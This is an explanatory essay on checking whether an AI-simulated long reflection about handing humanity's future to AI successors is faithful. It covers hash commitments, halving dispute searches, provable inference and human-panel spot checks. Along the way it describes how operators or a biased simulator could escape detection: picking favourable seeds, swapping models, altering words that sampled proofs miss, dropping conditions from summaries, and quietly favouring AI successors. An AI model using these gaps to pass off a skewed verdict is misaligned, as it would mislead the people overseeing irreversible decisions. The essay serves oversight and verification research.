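# Checking whether an AI-simulated long reflection is faithful without rerunning it

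## What an AI-simulated long reflection is and why it cannot be rerun

A long reflection is a proposed period of moral deliberation, lasting centuries or more, that humanity would hold before making irreversible decisions about its future. The usual example of such a decision is settling other star systems, and another is letting AI successors inherit the future. In an AI-simulated long reflection, an AI system, the simulator, would generate what human participants would say to one another and what they would conclude, use those conclusions in further debates, and report a final answer, the verdict, after a few weeks. People outside the project would then have to decide whether to believe that humans would have reached this verdict. They could not find out by holding the centuries-long debate themselves, so they would have to examine the computation in pieces.

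### The original proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill sketched the idea of a long reflection in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). He imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is of value, in a civilisation that had already cut its risk of extinction to almost nothing, before it made any major effort to spread to the stars. Humanity might last for billions of years, he reasoned, so it would lose almost nothing by spending 10,000 of them this way. Nobody meant the length to be precise, and early statements of the idea vary widely. MichaelA (2020) collected them in *Quotes about the long reflection*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The figures range from "tens of thousands of years" in a Global Priorities Institute research agenda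 to a million years in another interview with MacAskill.

The proposal rests on an argument about moral error. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was clever and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because some people's good life depended on it. If he could be so wrong, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find abominable, and a civilisation that spread across the galaxy now would take those views with it. MacAskill therefore advises keeping options open and gathering moral information first.

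Toby Ord, another philosopher, made the long reflection the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum post *What is existential security* quotes the phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning the risk of permanently losing its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, and it starts working to achieve its potential only after reflecting.

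The early texts left it unclear how much of the reflection AI should do. Ord addressed this in 2026, in the discussion under Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026). He had pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence and ideally lasting thousands of years. He did not want to give it a formal structure, noting that philosophy had none during the last three thousand years of moral progress and that attempts to formalise the process might get it stuck in traps. He preferred help from narrow, safe tools modelled on Wikipedia and theorem provers. MacAskill allowed AI a larger part. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people keep the judgement about right and wrong, or hand it over very gradually. He called telling AIs to figure out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do".

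A simulated reflection requires less of the AI than the instruction MacAskill called reckless, since the AI is supposed to report what people would decide and leave out its own moral opinions. But the reflection has to be formally structured throughout, because a computer can only run a process that someone has specified, and Ord was wary of formal structure.

### Computing the outcome

The idea of defining the result of reflection and leaving a machine to work it out is older than the phrase "long reflection". The general approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page explains this as specifying an AI's values as, for instance, whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down directly.

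The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a specification exact. It has two parts, which he later separated in a comment under the forum post *What is paul-boxing?*. One part is a model of a person: collect data on what the person perceives and does, and take the simplest model consistent with those observed inputs and outputs. The other is what Christiano called "explicit" extrapolation. Put the modelled person in a favourable environment, with powerful computing resources to help, and see what values they eventually settle on. If D stands for the data, M(D) for the simplest model that fits them and E for the environment, the AI's goal is

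U = whatever M(D) finally outputs when it runs in E.

Nobody needs to be able to run this program, and in practice it would take an absurdly long time. The definition only has to single out one answer, about which an AI could then reason, much as mathematicians reason about numbers too large to write down. Christiano was modest about the result. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He thought it was the first precise goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without caveats would not obviously bring about something terrible. (He later worried that hypothetical humans so unlike real ones might reach conclusions different from ours.)

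A commenter on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI and rationality, doubted that anyone would need to hold a long reflection. To host it safely, some intelligence would have to shield humanity from every influence that would corrupt its values while letting through those that would improve them. The commenter guessed that an intelligence able to tell these apart would already understand enough to take shortcuts and calculate most of the answer, which the commenter called a "Hard Reflection". Another participant suggested writing the future civilisation as a story, with no plan, following wherever the people in it lead, and running many such stories to quickly approximate what people would eventually decide. This method sounds much more practical now than it would have before language models.

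The shortcut argument may well be right about the intelligence doing the calculating, but it doesn't help the people who have to trust the result, because they lack the understanding that makes the shortcut possible.

More recent proposals are based on the speed of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year while human research effort grows by about 4%, and argues that this difference would produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human thought would not speed up to match. The paper compares this to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Irreversible decisions would follow one another quickly, leaving no time for a reflection lasting centuries.

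One response is to let the machines do the reflecting too. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* supposes that AI-assisted reflection might at some point make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, mentions unpublished discussions that take seriously a reflection of mere weeks, with many very fast AIs doing the bulk of the thinking. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more cautious, and holds that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI systems.)

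These proposals mostly leave open whether the AIs would argue in their own right or reproduce the arguments of people. The difference matters a great deal for checking the outcome. AIs arguing in their own right would have to persuade us on the merits. The result of a simulation is an empirical claim that humans would have reached the same conclusion, which can be false however good the arguments sound.

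### What a run would consist of

For example, operators might simulate a long reflection on whether humanity should hand its future to AI successors. They start with that question and a program, declared in advance, that splits it into sub-debates. Each sub-debate is a bounded discussion with its own question (such as whether an AI can suffer, or what people owe to descendants they will never meet), a briefing and a dozen simulated participants. The simulator writes what each participant contributes and then the group's conclusion, called the finding.

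The sub-debates are organised into successive generations. Participants in the first generation start from present-day knowledge and opinion. In each later generation, the briefings include findings from earlier ones, so a group discussing the rights of digital minds in generation 20 takes for granted whatever earlier groups settled about consciousness. The run has 40 generations of 25,000 sub-debates each, one million in all. If each generation represents ten years of public argument, the run represents 400 years. In the last generation, every sub-debate takes up the original question, and 14,500 of the 25,000 favour the handover, so the verdict is 58% in favour.

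A million debates is tiny beside the reflection MacAskill described. With 12 participants each, the run has 12 million seats. If every sub-debate represented a full week of discussion, that would come to about 230,000 person-years. Ten billion people over 10,000 years make 100 trillion person-years, more than 400 million times as many. So the run represents one particular deliberation, not all of humanity thinking things over, and somebody has to choose its questions, its briefings and their order. That choice may matter because, as a reader of Dai's essay argued, everything people learn changes how they take in what they learn next, so slight variants of the same reflection could end in vehement disagreement.

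### Faithful and correct

A verdict is faithful if it matches what the specified human deliberation would have produced, and correct if it is morally right. Suppose someone in Aristotle's Athens had used a perfect simulator to run a short reflection among the city's free men. The simulated men would very likely have concluded that slavery was acceptable, and that verdict would have been faithful but morally wrong. Conversely, a simulator that made its participants a little kinder than real people might produce a better but unfaithful verdict. The checks available to outsiders provide evidence about whether a verdict is faithful, not whether it is correct.

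How much a faithful verdict can differ from a correct one depends on one's view of morality, which readers of Dai's essay debated using an analogy from arithmetic. One reader compared ethics to factoring a very large number, where a person can follow the best procedure they know for a hundred years and still miss a factor. Another replied that a number has the same factors whatever anyone does, but on a broadly Humean view, which grounds values in people's own attitudes, the output of the reflection *is* the goal, so there is nothing further for it to miss. Someone who holds the Humean view and endorses the specified deliberation can therefore treat a faithful verdict as correct. If the factoring analogy is right, a faithful verdict is evidence about what is right, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well people reason about morality when they have time. Dai doubts that more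 time to think would be enough to cure human flaws such as being bad at philosophy, not noticing it, and falling for plausible-sounding arguments.

Showing that a verdict is faithful does not settle whether it should bind anyone. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) identifies functions of democracy that language models cannot, in principle, serve.

### Why outsiders cannot redo it

The most direct way to check a simulated long reflection is to repeat it with real people, but that would take about as long as the reflection the simulation was meant to replace. Money could speed up only part of the work. With 300,000 volunteers, an organiser could hold all 25,000 sub-debates of one generation at the same time, but the generations would still have to follow one another because each depends on what the last one found. The participants in generation 30 are also supposed to have grown up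 with the conclusions of generations 1 to 29 as common sense. Nobody can recruit such people today, because they would have to be born into a society that had already spent three centuries on the argument.

There is also no original to compare the simulation with. A pollster can check a prediction against the election result a few weeks later, but the 400-year debate behind the verdict never took place, and no later event will show what the participants would have said. Once humanity acts on the verdict and hands its future to AI successors, it loses for good the chance to hold the debate while its outcome could still decide anything.

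The simulator itself could run again, and that would be cheap. If the operators use the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the program's chance choices), they should get the same transcripts back, which is useful for catching tampering and useless for catching bias. With fresh seeds the transcripts will differ, but the new run still draws on the same model of human beings. Write h for the share in favour that the human deliberation would have produced, b for the simulator's bias and eᵢ for the luck of run number i, which averages out to zero. Then the verdict of each run is

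Vᵢ = h + b + eᵢ

and the average over many runs approaches h + b. Repetition removes the luck and leaves the bias exactly as large as before. Say that real people would have come out at 47% in favour, that the simulator leans 11 points towards the handover, and that luck typically moves a run by one point. A hundred independent runs would then average about 58%, with a standard error of a tenth of a point. It would look like overwhelming confirmation of a majority that never would have existed.

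Simulating many participants offers no protection either. Another reader of Dai's essay attributed moral progress to ideas spreading through a network of people who have different blind spots and can point out each other's errors. The reader feared that handing society's thinking to AIs would leave a few "hugely-prolific, mode-collapsed nodes" in charge of it. A mode-collapsed model keeps producing the same narrow range of answers. A single model may simulate all 12 million participants in the reflection, in which case they would all share its blind spots.

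There may also be a moral objection to a rerun. A LessWrong commenter was unsure whether anyone could predict long stretches of human thinking well enough without modelling the thinkers in so much detail that they would matter morally. If that much detail is needed, rerunning the reflection to audit it would create a second population with moral claims of its own. The first run would have created one too, so this is also a reason to hesitate over simulating a long reflection at all. The concern is strongest for the simulators people would most want to use, because the more accurately a simulator follows human thought, the more likely it is that the simulated thinkers matter morally.

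### Four claims behind one verdict

The remaining option is to check the run without redoing it. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which means finding ways for weak or slow judges to check the work of more capable AI systems. Here the judges are ordinary people, and the work is a million debates, more than they could read in a lifetime.

It helps to see that "58% in favour", offered as the outcome of a human reflection, rests on four separate claims:

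1. The operators ran the program they had declared.
2. Each sub-debate went as real people would have taken it, given the same question and briefing.
3. The steps add up to the outcome that humans would have reached.
4. The reported verdict matches the record, meaning the stored transcript of every sub-debate with the inputs, model versions and random seeds that produced it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Operators who run short of money after generation 12 might switch to a cheaper model without disclosing it. They would then not have run the declared program, even if the cheaper model imitates people just as well. Or they might run exactly what they declared, but the simulated participants concede to good arguments more readily than real people would. The final report can also mislead. For example, 6,000 of the 14,500 favourable findings might approve the handover only if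 the successors turn out to be conscious, and the report might leave that condition out of the headline figure.

The claim that the steps add up follows from the claim about the individual sub-debates only if every finding is right. It is the easiest claim to overlook because it seems to follow regardless. Even if 99% of the findings matched what a group of real people would have found, the run would still contain 10,000 wrong ones, and changing 2,001 findings in the last generation is enough to reverse the majority. Errors scattered in all directions may cancel out, but they may not if they lean the same way and later generations build on them. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raised a similar worry that in any long reflection, each step of reasoning may be mistaken, so a catastrophic mistake becomes more likely the more steps people take before checking themselves against the world.

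The claims also call for different evidence. If the operators keep good records, an outsider can hope to establish from files and machines, with near certainty, whether they ran the declared program and whether the verdict matches the record. Experiments can partly test whether a sub-debate went as real people would have taken it. Researchers can give a human panel the same briefing, have it hold the sub-debate, and compare the findings. No single experiment can test whether the steps combine into a faithful reflection, because the history they would be compared with did not happen.

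The checkers in the example can convene 300 human panels of 12 people each, or 3,600 people in total. These panels can hold only about one in every 3,333 sub-debates, so how the checkers choose those sub-debates matters a great deal.

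## Recording the run and confirming that it was carried out as declared

Outsiders can check whether the operators ran the program they declared, and whether the verdict matches the record, only if the operators prepare for these checks before the run begins.

### Fixing the record before anyone inspects it

The operators first publish the program, which includes the rule for splitting the question into sub-debates, the instructions to the simulator, the rule for choosing which earlier findings go into a briefing, and the rule for counting the final findings. They also publish a fingerprint of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and a rule for the random seeds.

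The operators should not pick the random seeds themselves. If chance typically shifts a run's result by about one point, operators who secretly ran the whole reflection a hundred times and kept the most favourable run would gain about two and a half points, even though every transcript would be genuine. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving what a language model computed, in which each seed depends on a number the client supplies. For a reflection, that number could come from a public lottery drawn after the operators have published everything else.

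The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes, in such a way that nobody knows how to find two files with the same string. Once the run is over, the operators use the same function to commit to all the transcripts at once, by building a hash tree. With only four sub-debates, A to D, and H for the hash function, the tree looks like this:

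```
              root = H(ab, cd)
             /                \
       ab = H(a, b)        cd = H(c, d)
        /       \           /       \
   a = H(A)  b = H(B)  c = H(C)  d = H(D)
```

The operators publish only the root. When a checker later asks for sub-debate C, they hand over its transcript together with d and ab. The checker computes c from the transcript, cd from c and d, and the root from ab and cd, then compares the result with the published root. If the operators have changed even a comma in C, the two won't match. A tree over a million sub-debates has 20 levels, so to check one of them, the checker needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, along with the transcript. Each leaf should hold the transcript, briefing, seed, model version and finding, and the numbers of the earlier sub-debates whose findings went into the briefing.

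The root has to be public before the checkers choose what to inspect. Operators who knew in advance which 300 sub-debates would go to human panels could simulate those with care and write the other 999,700 to suit themselves. Even without advance knowledge, operators who had fixed nothing could fit each answer to the questions they had already received. (Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this problem in another way, by resetting an AI to an earlier state before each question.)

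The record is also small enough to copy. At 12,000 words per sub-debate, a million transcripts take up roughly 70 gigabytes, so the operators could deposit complete copies with several archives on the day they publish the root.

A matching root shows that nobody has altered the record since the commitment, but not where the record came from. The operators could have committed to a million transcripts that they wrote themselves.

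### Finding the first step in dispute

A second operator can test the record by running the same program. If both runs end in the same root, and at least one of the operators is honest, the record is genuine. If the roots differ, the checkers have to decide who is right, and they may not have the hardware to simulate a million debates. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a client with little computing power can get the correct answer from several servers, as long as at least one of them is honest.

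Their method uses the fact that two operators who begin in the same state and finish in different ones must part at some particular step. Number the sub-debates from 1 to 1,000,000 and let each operator keep a running fingerprint that covers everything so far. Once the two histories differ, the fingerprints differ from then on. A referee asks both operators for the fingerprint at the halfway point. If the two match, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise it lies in the first. The referee then halves the remaining stretch in the same way. Suppose that the operators first part at sub-debate 612,345:

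| Question | Fingerprint after sub-debate | Do they match? | Stretch still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 | yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | no | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | no | 500,001 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | yes | 562,501 to 625,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 612,344 | yes | 612,345 only |

Twenty questions are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The referee then runs only the disputed sub-debate, a millionth of the work, using the declared model and the briefing and seed on which both operators agree, and checks whose transcript the model produces. Later transcripts will probably differ too, since their briefings build on this one, but the referee can ignore them.

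*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. It replaces the halving with rounds in which each party sends up to about a hundred fingerprints, so a dispute over a million steps would take three rounds. It then narrows the dispute to one mathematical operation inside the model, so the referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources that the model requires. The whole process takes at least twice as much computation as a single run, because two parties do the work, but less than ten times as much.

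Showing that one operator was dishonest does not show that the other was honest. As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, the referee still accepts a wrong result if every party is dishonest, and operators who collude on the same false record never trigger a dispute. It would therefore make sense to give the second run to people with a strong motive to find fault, such as opponents of the handover.

### When honest runs differ

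The search also fails if two honest operators can get different results, and with language models they usually do. Computers round the numbers they add, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits, and the order of addition depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. This small difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the text then continues differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all randomness in word choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs. In a simulated reflection, one changed word in the first generation could alter a finding and, through the briefings, every later generation.

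Engineers can remove the differences by forcing every chip to add in the same order. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that does this, but it slowed a small Llama model by around 60%. Using only one type of chip is simpler. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip, all of which matched bit for bit, while a different type gave slightly different numbers. Operators who take this approach should declare the type of chip along with the program.

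If the run did not use such precautions, checkers can fall back on statistics. Karvonen and colleagues feed the finished text through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed. For each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) the model computes a score

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

where ℓᵢ measures how well the token fits, gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines, and the temperature T sets how much chance counts. The model picks the token with the highest z. The checker measures how far the token in the transcript falls short of that maximum. In honest runs the two tokens were identical more than 98% of the time, and 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, a model whose weights someone had compressed to four bits. A switch to a cheaper model after generation 12 would probably show up within a single transcript.

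Smaller changes are harder to see. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled different chips, they had trouble detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in one of their models, which matters because temperature affects how varied the simulated participants are. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a single inserted "not", so checkers should look at the largest shortfall as well as the average.

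Another method, *TOPLOC*, stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity for every 32 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues object that such fingerprints only show that the model could have processed the text. Operators could write a debate by hand, run it through the model and get valid fingerprints.

### Proving what the model computed

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for a second run or an honest rival. The operator turns the model's whole calculation into equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main tool, a protocol called sumcheck, which tests a claimed total of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds because each round halves the number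 of terms, as in the halving search. Checking a finished proof takes from milliseconds to about a minute, but producing one takes a lot of computation.

The overhead of proving inference, relative to running the model alone, has fallen very quickly. Early in 2025 Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times or more. Later that year Karvonen and colleagues still called proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token text from a 13-billion-parameter model. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, but newer systems prove a whole text at once. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg's Sable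 takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself for models of around 30 billion parameters.

At those rates operators could prove an entire reflection. Sable takes 398 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a text of 16,384 tokens, about 12,000 words. Proving a million such texts would take a thousand processors less than five days and cost around $275,000 at the rental price Solberg uses. But 12,000 words is little more than an hour of talk. A sub-debate that reproduced a week of discussion as one continuous text would cost hundreds of times as much to prove as one 12,000-word text, because part of the calculation grows with the square of the length.

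What a proof covers matters as much as how hard it is to produce. Sable covers every generated token, the random choices and the point where the text stops. But it proves a whole-number version of the model, whose top-ranked next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in one test, so anyone comparing the simulator with human panels would have to test that version. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worked out in theory how to prove results when both sides round, which may eventually make the conversion to whole numbers unnecessary. FlashProve, by Solberg's account, checks a single token under its default settings, does not check random choices, and accepts a text that someone has cut short, which could remove a dissenter who spoke last in a debate.

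*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the model's ordinary arithmetic and proves only random samples of a computation the provider has already committed to. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k samples detect it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this tolerance with cost-cutting providers in mind. Someone who wants a particular verdict would pay for the full computation and then change a few words, which Song explicitly does not try to prevent. Lowering the tolerance from 50% to 10% multiplies the proving work by about 6.6, and an answer with one altered word would still pass.

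All of these proofs also rest on mathematical problems that cryptographers assume are hard. Guan and colleagues warn that AI is increasingly testing such assumptions. They cite AI-found results, still under review when they wrote, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. If those results hold, they also lead to a faster attack on elliptic curves, which some proof systems use for their commitments. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions instead, so the attack is less of a concern for them, though nobody has proved that hash functions are secure either. The archived copies would expose a substituted transcript even if someone broke the hash function.

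### Tracing the verdict back to the record

A summary can be misleading even if the record passes all these checks. For example, a summary could correctly report that 58% of the findings favour the handover but omit that 6,000 of these depend on the successors being conscious. Only 34% of all the findings support the handover without that condition.

The verdict should be a calculation that anyone can repeat. Each finding should have separate fields for the answer, its conditions and any dissent, and the operators should declare before the run how they will count conditional answers. They can then publish the last generation in full and let outsiders count the answers. A proof that a language model wrote the final report doesn't show that the report is accurate. Song's proofs don't cover summaries by other models unless the provider commits to those models too.

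Summaries inside the run are harder to check, because every briefing condenses earlier findings and can leave something out. Suppose that in finding 981,204, from generation 40, the participants favour the handover because digital minds have the rights of persons. Their briefing cites finding 512,077, from generation 21, in which participants granted those rights only to minds that can suffer. That finding cites number 43,310, from generation 2, in which participants concluded that nobody could yet tell whether digital minds suffer. Even if every sub-debate was recorded exactly as the simulator generated it, the final finding would still depend on digital minds being able to suffer, a condition that a summary left out.

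Checkers can find such losses by opening the cited leaves and comparing each briefing with its sources. Each briefing has five citations, so the number of paths grows fivefold with each step back. Checkers cannot follow every path, but they can follow some at random. A path from generation 40 back to generation 1 has 39 links, so even if only 2% of citations distort their source, 55% of these paths contain at least one distortion.

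To catch findings that the briefings ignored, checkers have to start from early findings and look for later briefings that should have used them, because following citations backwards only leads to findings that were cited. Checkers can judge whether a briefing should have used a finding only if the operators declared the selection rule in advance.

A run can pass every check even if its simulated participants give way to clever arguments more readily than real people would. Two hostile operators could produce identical transcripts containing this flaw, so their roots would match and the halving search would find nothing to dispute. Every proof could still be valid, and the report could still include every condition.

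## Spot-checking sampled sub-debates with human panels

To find out whether the simulated participants behave like real people, the checkers need to compare them with real people. Each of their 300 panels of 12 volunteers can hold one of the recorded sub-debates. How much the checkers learn about the other 999,700 sub-debates depends on how they choose the sample and how often human panels disagree among themselves.

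### Drawing and holding the sub-debates

The checkers draw the sample after the operators have committed to the record. They take a number from a fresh public lottery and use a formula they announced beforehand to turn it into 300 sub-debate numbers. They must keep every sub-debate they draw, because if they swapped awkward ones for easier ones, their results would describe only the easy part of the record.

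For each sub-debate, someone who takes no further part separates the question, briefing and participant descriptions from the transcript and finding. Recruiters then look for 12 people who fit the descriptions. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens deliberate on a public question, already have tools for this. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), at least 40 assemblies have used one published algorithm for selecting panels fairly.

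Matching people on age and education isn't enough, because their initial opinions also affect their final ones. In *Commercial use of health data*, Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019) describe two citizens' juries on the use of English patient records. They chose 36 jurors from 694 applicants, with quotas for gender, age, ethnicity, education and willingness to share medical data. Each jury also had four reserves, one of whom had to step in.

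The panel gets the same briefing, instructions and amount of time as the simulated group. Nobody in the room knows what the simulator concluded, including the facilitator, who might otherwise steer the discussion unintentionally. Sessions still differ despite these controls. Tully and colleagues ran two juries a week apart with the same witnesses and facilitators, and several jurors thought the witnesses' question-and-answer sessions seemed rehearsed, particularly the second time.

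The scorers should see human and simulated findings mixed in one format, without knowing which is which. They should apply the counting rule that the operators declared before the run, which should also specify whether a conditional approval matches an outright one. Scorers who chose the rule afterwards could produce almost any match rate. The checkers then publish all 300 comparisons and report any panels that broke up without a finding.

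### How many errors the panels would catch

It is easiest to begin by pretending that human panels never disagree with one another, so that every mismatch exposes an error by the simulator. If the simulator is wrong in a fraction e of all sub-debates, n randomly drawn ones are all right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. As with randomly sampled proofs, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is therefore

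P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With 300 panels, this gives:

| Wrong sub-debates | Number in the record | Chance of at least one mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| one in a million | 1 | 0.03% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the record, so 300 panels would be about as informative for a billion sub-debates as for a million. If all 300 match, the checkers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the findings are wrong. But that allows almost 10,000 wrong findings among a million, which could easily reverse the majority.

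Spot checks are good at finding recurring problems, such as a general tendency to concede too early, but very poor at finding isolated errors. If 0.1% of findings are wrong, about 3,000 panels give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only one finding is wrong, the same chance of catching it requires 950,000 panels. The panels would therefore be unlikely to catch an operator who had rigged a single crucial sub-debate.

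### How often human panels disagree

Real panels disagree with each other, partly because 12 people are a small sample. Suppose 70% of a population would favour a proposal after deliberating on it, and a panel needs at least seven of its 12 votes to approve it. A random panel would then approve it 88% of the time, and two panels would reach different findings 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time. The two panels would disagree 45% of the time if 60% of the population were in favour, and 4% of the time if 80% were.

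Larger panels would reduce this noise. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, study a model in which a panel picks the option closest to its members' preferences overall. They prove that the panel size needed to keep the risk of a badly unrepresentative decision below δ grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ and does not depend on population size. Full citizens' assemblies have around 100 members and meet for five to thirty days, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). But the simulated groups have 12 participants, so the fair comparison is with human groups of 12, even though their results are noisier. The 3,600 volunteers would also be enough for only 36 full assemblies.

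There isn't much evidence on how often parallel panels disagree. Tully and colleagues' two juries, each with 18 members, considered eight possible uses of patient data, and the most common answer was the same in both juries for all eight. But how much the juries agreed depends on the scoring rule. One proposed use was to help family doctors identify frail elderly people who needed extra care. Thirteen jurors in York found it acceptable for researchers to use the data this way, and nine did in Manchester, exactly half. If a finding required a majority, the juries would have disagreed on this use. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that assemblies often pass on only recommendations with more than 75% support, and under that rule the juries would have disagreed on two of the eight uses.

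Deliberation seems to have added some of the variation. Before the juries met, 16 Manchester jurors and 14 York jurors accepted the use of data on frail patients. Manchester's support then fell by seven, to nine, while York's fell by one, to 13. But on a question about software for diagnosing sepsis, the juries started at eight and five and both finished at 15. Eight questions and two juries are far too few to establish how often juries disagree. Even if the eight answers were independent, agreement on all of them would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 31%.

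Mock juries, in which volunteers watch a filmed trial and then deliberate, provide a larger sample. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* used 64 of them. Half could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven", which is also an acquittal. STV News' *Scrapping not proven verdict 'could shift jurors to guilty'* reports that 26 of these 32 juries acquitted, so two picked at random would have had a 31% chance of disagreeing about whether to convict. The 32 juries varied in size, and some watched a rape trial while others watched an assault trial, so the rate for identical juries hearing one case would probably be lower.

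A human disagreement rate of 20% is a reasonable working figure, but checkers would need to measure the rate for their own questions, because people disagree much more on some questions than on others.

### Telling a bad simulator from ordinary noise

If two human panels disagree 20% of the time, a perfectly faithful simulator will also disagree with a human panel 20% of the time, because its findings are like those of another human panel. Checkers should therefore expect 60 mismatches in 300 sub-debates, and a single mismatch doesn't show that the simulator is unfaithful. The detection formula no longer helps, because even a perfect simulator is practically certain to produce at least one mismatch.

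The checkers have to compare rates instead. Suppose that they want to distinguish a simulator with a 25% mismatch rate from a faithful one at 20%. They accept a 5% risk of wrongly accusing the faithful simulator and want an 80% chance of catching the other one. The standard formula for the number of panels gives

n = [1.96·√(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.84·√(0.25 × 0.75)]² / 0.05² ≈ 530

With 300 panels, the chance of catching it is only about 57%. That chance would reach 80% if the simulator's mismatch rate were around 27%.

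The Scottish researchers had the same difficulty. Their 64 juries differed in size, in the verdicts available and in the majority required, but the Scottish Government reports that there were too few juries in each condition to show significant differences in jury verdicts. Individual jurors' votes did show some significant differences. Checkers should therefore record each panellist's private opinion as well as the group's finding. However, the simulated reflection passes group findings on to later generations, and individual votes don't predict those findings in any simple way.

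The figure of 530 also assumes that the checkers already know how often two human panels disagree. They can avoid this assumption by giving each of 150 sub-debates to two human panels. On a yes-or-no question, the two panels and the simulated group either all agree or split two to one. If the simulator is faithful, the simulated group should be the odd one out in a third of the splits. With a human disagreement rate of 20%, about 45 of the 150 sub-debates would split, and the simulated group should be alone in about 15. If it were alone in 22 or more, luck would be a poor explanation. Comparing the two human panels also gives an estimate of the human disagreement rate. But because each sub-debate needs two panels, the checkers can examine only half as many.

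Too few mismatches would also be suspicious. Suppose 89% of human panels would answer yes to some question, so that two of them disagree about 20% of the time. A simulator that always answered yes would disagree with a human panel only 11% of the time, and would seem to predict humans better than other humans do. But a reflection made up of these simulated panels would never produce the occasional dissenting finding that might send a human deliberation in another direction.

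Running three hundred panels would take a lot of people. Ipsos' *Getting inside the jury room* describes the Scottish study as the largest of its kind in the UK, and that study had only about a fifth as many groups. It involved 863 people over several months, with each jury watching a film of about an hour and then deliberating for up to 90 minutes. Tully and colleagues, who call citizens' juries "relatively costly", paid each juror £400 plus expenses for four days. At that rate, the checkers' 3,600 panellists would cost £1.44 million in fees, not counting rooms or facilitators.

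### Validating the simulator or correcting its answer

Once the checkers have their 300 comparisons, they can either treat a good match as grounds for trusting the simulator everywhere else or use the mismatches to adjust its overall answer. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine this choice for social scientists who use language models in place of experimental participants. They argue that only the second approach can support firm conclusions.

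In the first approach, which they call "validate-then-simulate", a researcher shows that a model resembles people on some tasks and then uses it on related tasks without adjustment. Their main objection is that errors can be small on average and still correlate with what the researcher is measuring. In one experiment they cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but an analysis that used those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a simulated reflection, a simulator could be accurate on nearly everything and still favour AI successors whenever their interests came up.

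Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions that a researcher would have to establish before simply substituting a model for people. First, the model must not have seen any of the relevant scenarios in training, since otherwise its performance on the test cases may overstate its ability. Second, replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change any average that the analysis relies on. This second condition is nearly impossible to demonstrate, because a researcher who could be confident of it would no longer need the simulation.

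The alternative, statistical calibration, keeps the human answers in the final calculation. It requires a properly drawn sample, and a recorded reflection has an advantage over most social science in this respect. Hullman and colleagues explain that random sampling from an explicitly defined, finite population allows valid estimates of a model's accuracy even if the model has memorised some of the cases. The record is such a population because it contains a million numbered sub-debates, all fixed before the draw. If the operators instead tested their simulator on 300 debates of their own choosing before the run, good results would be weak evidence about the million that followed.

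### Prediction-powered inference

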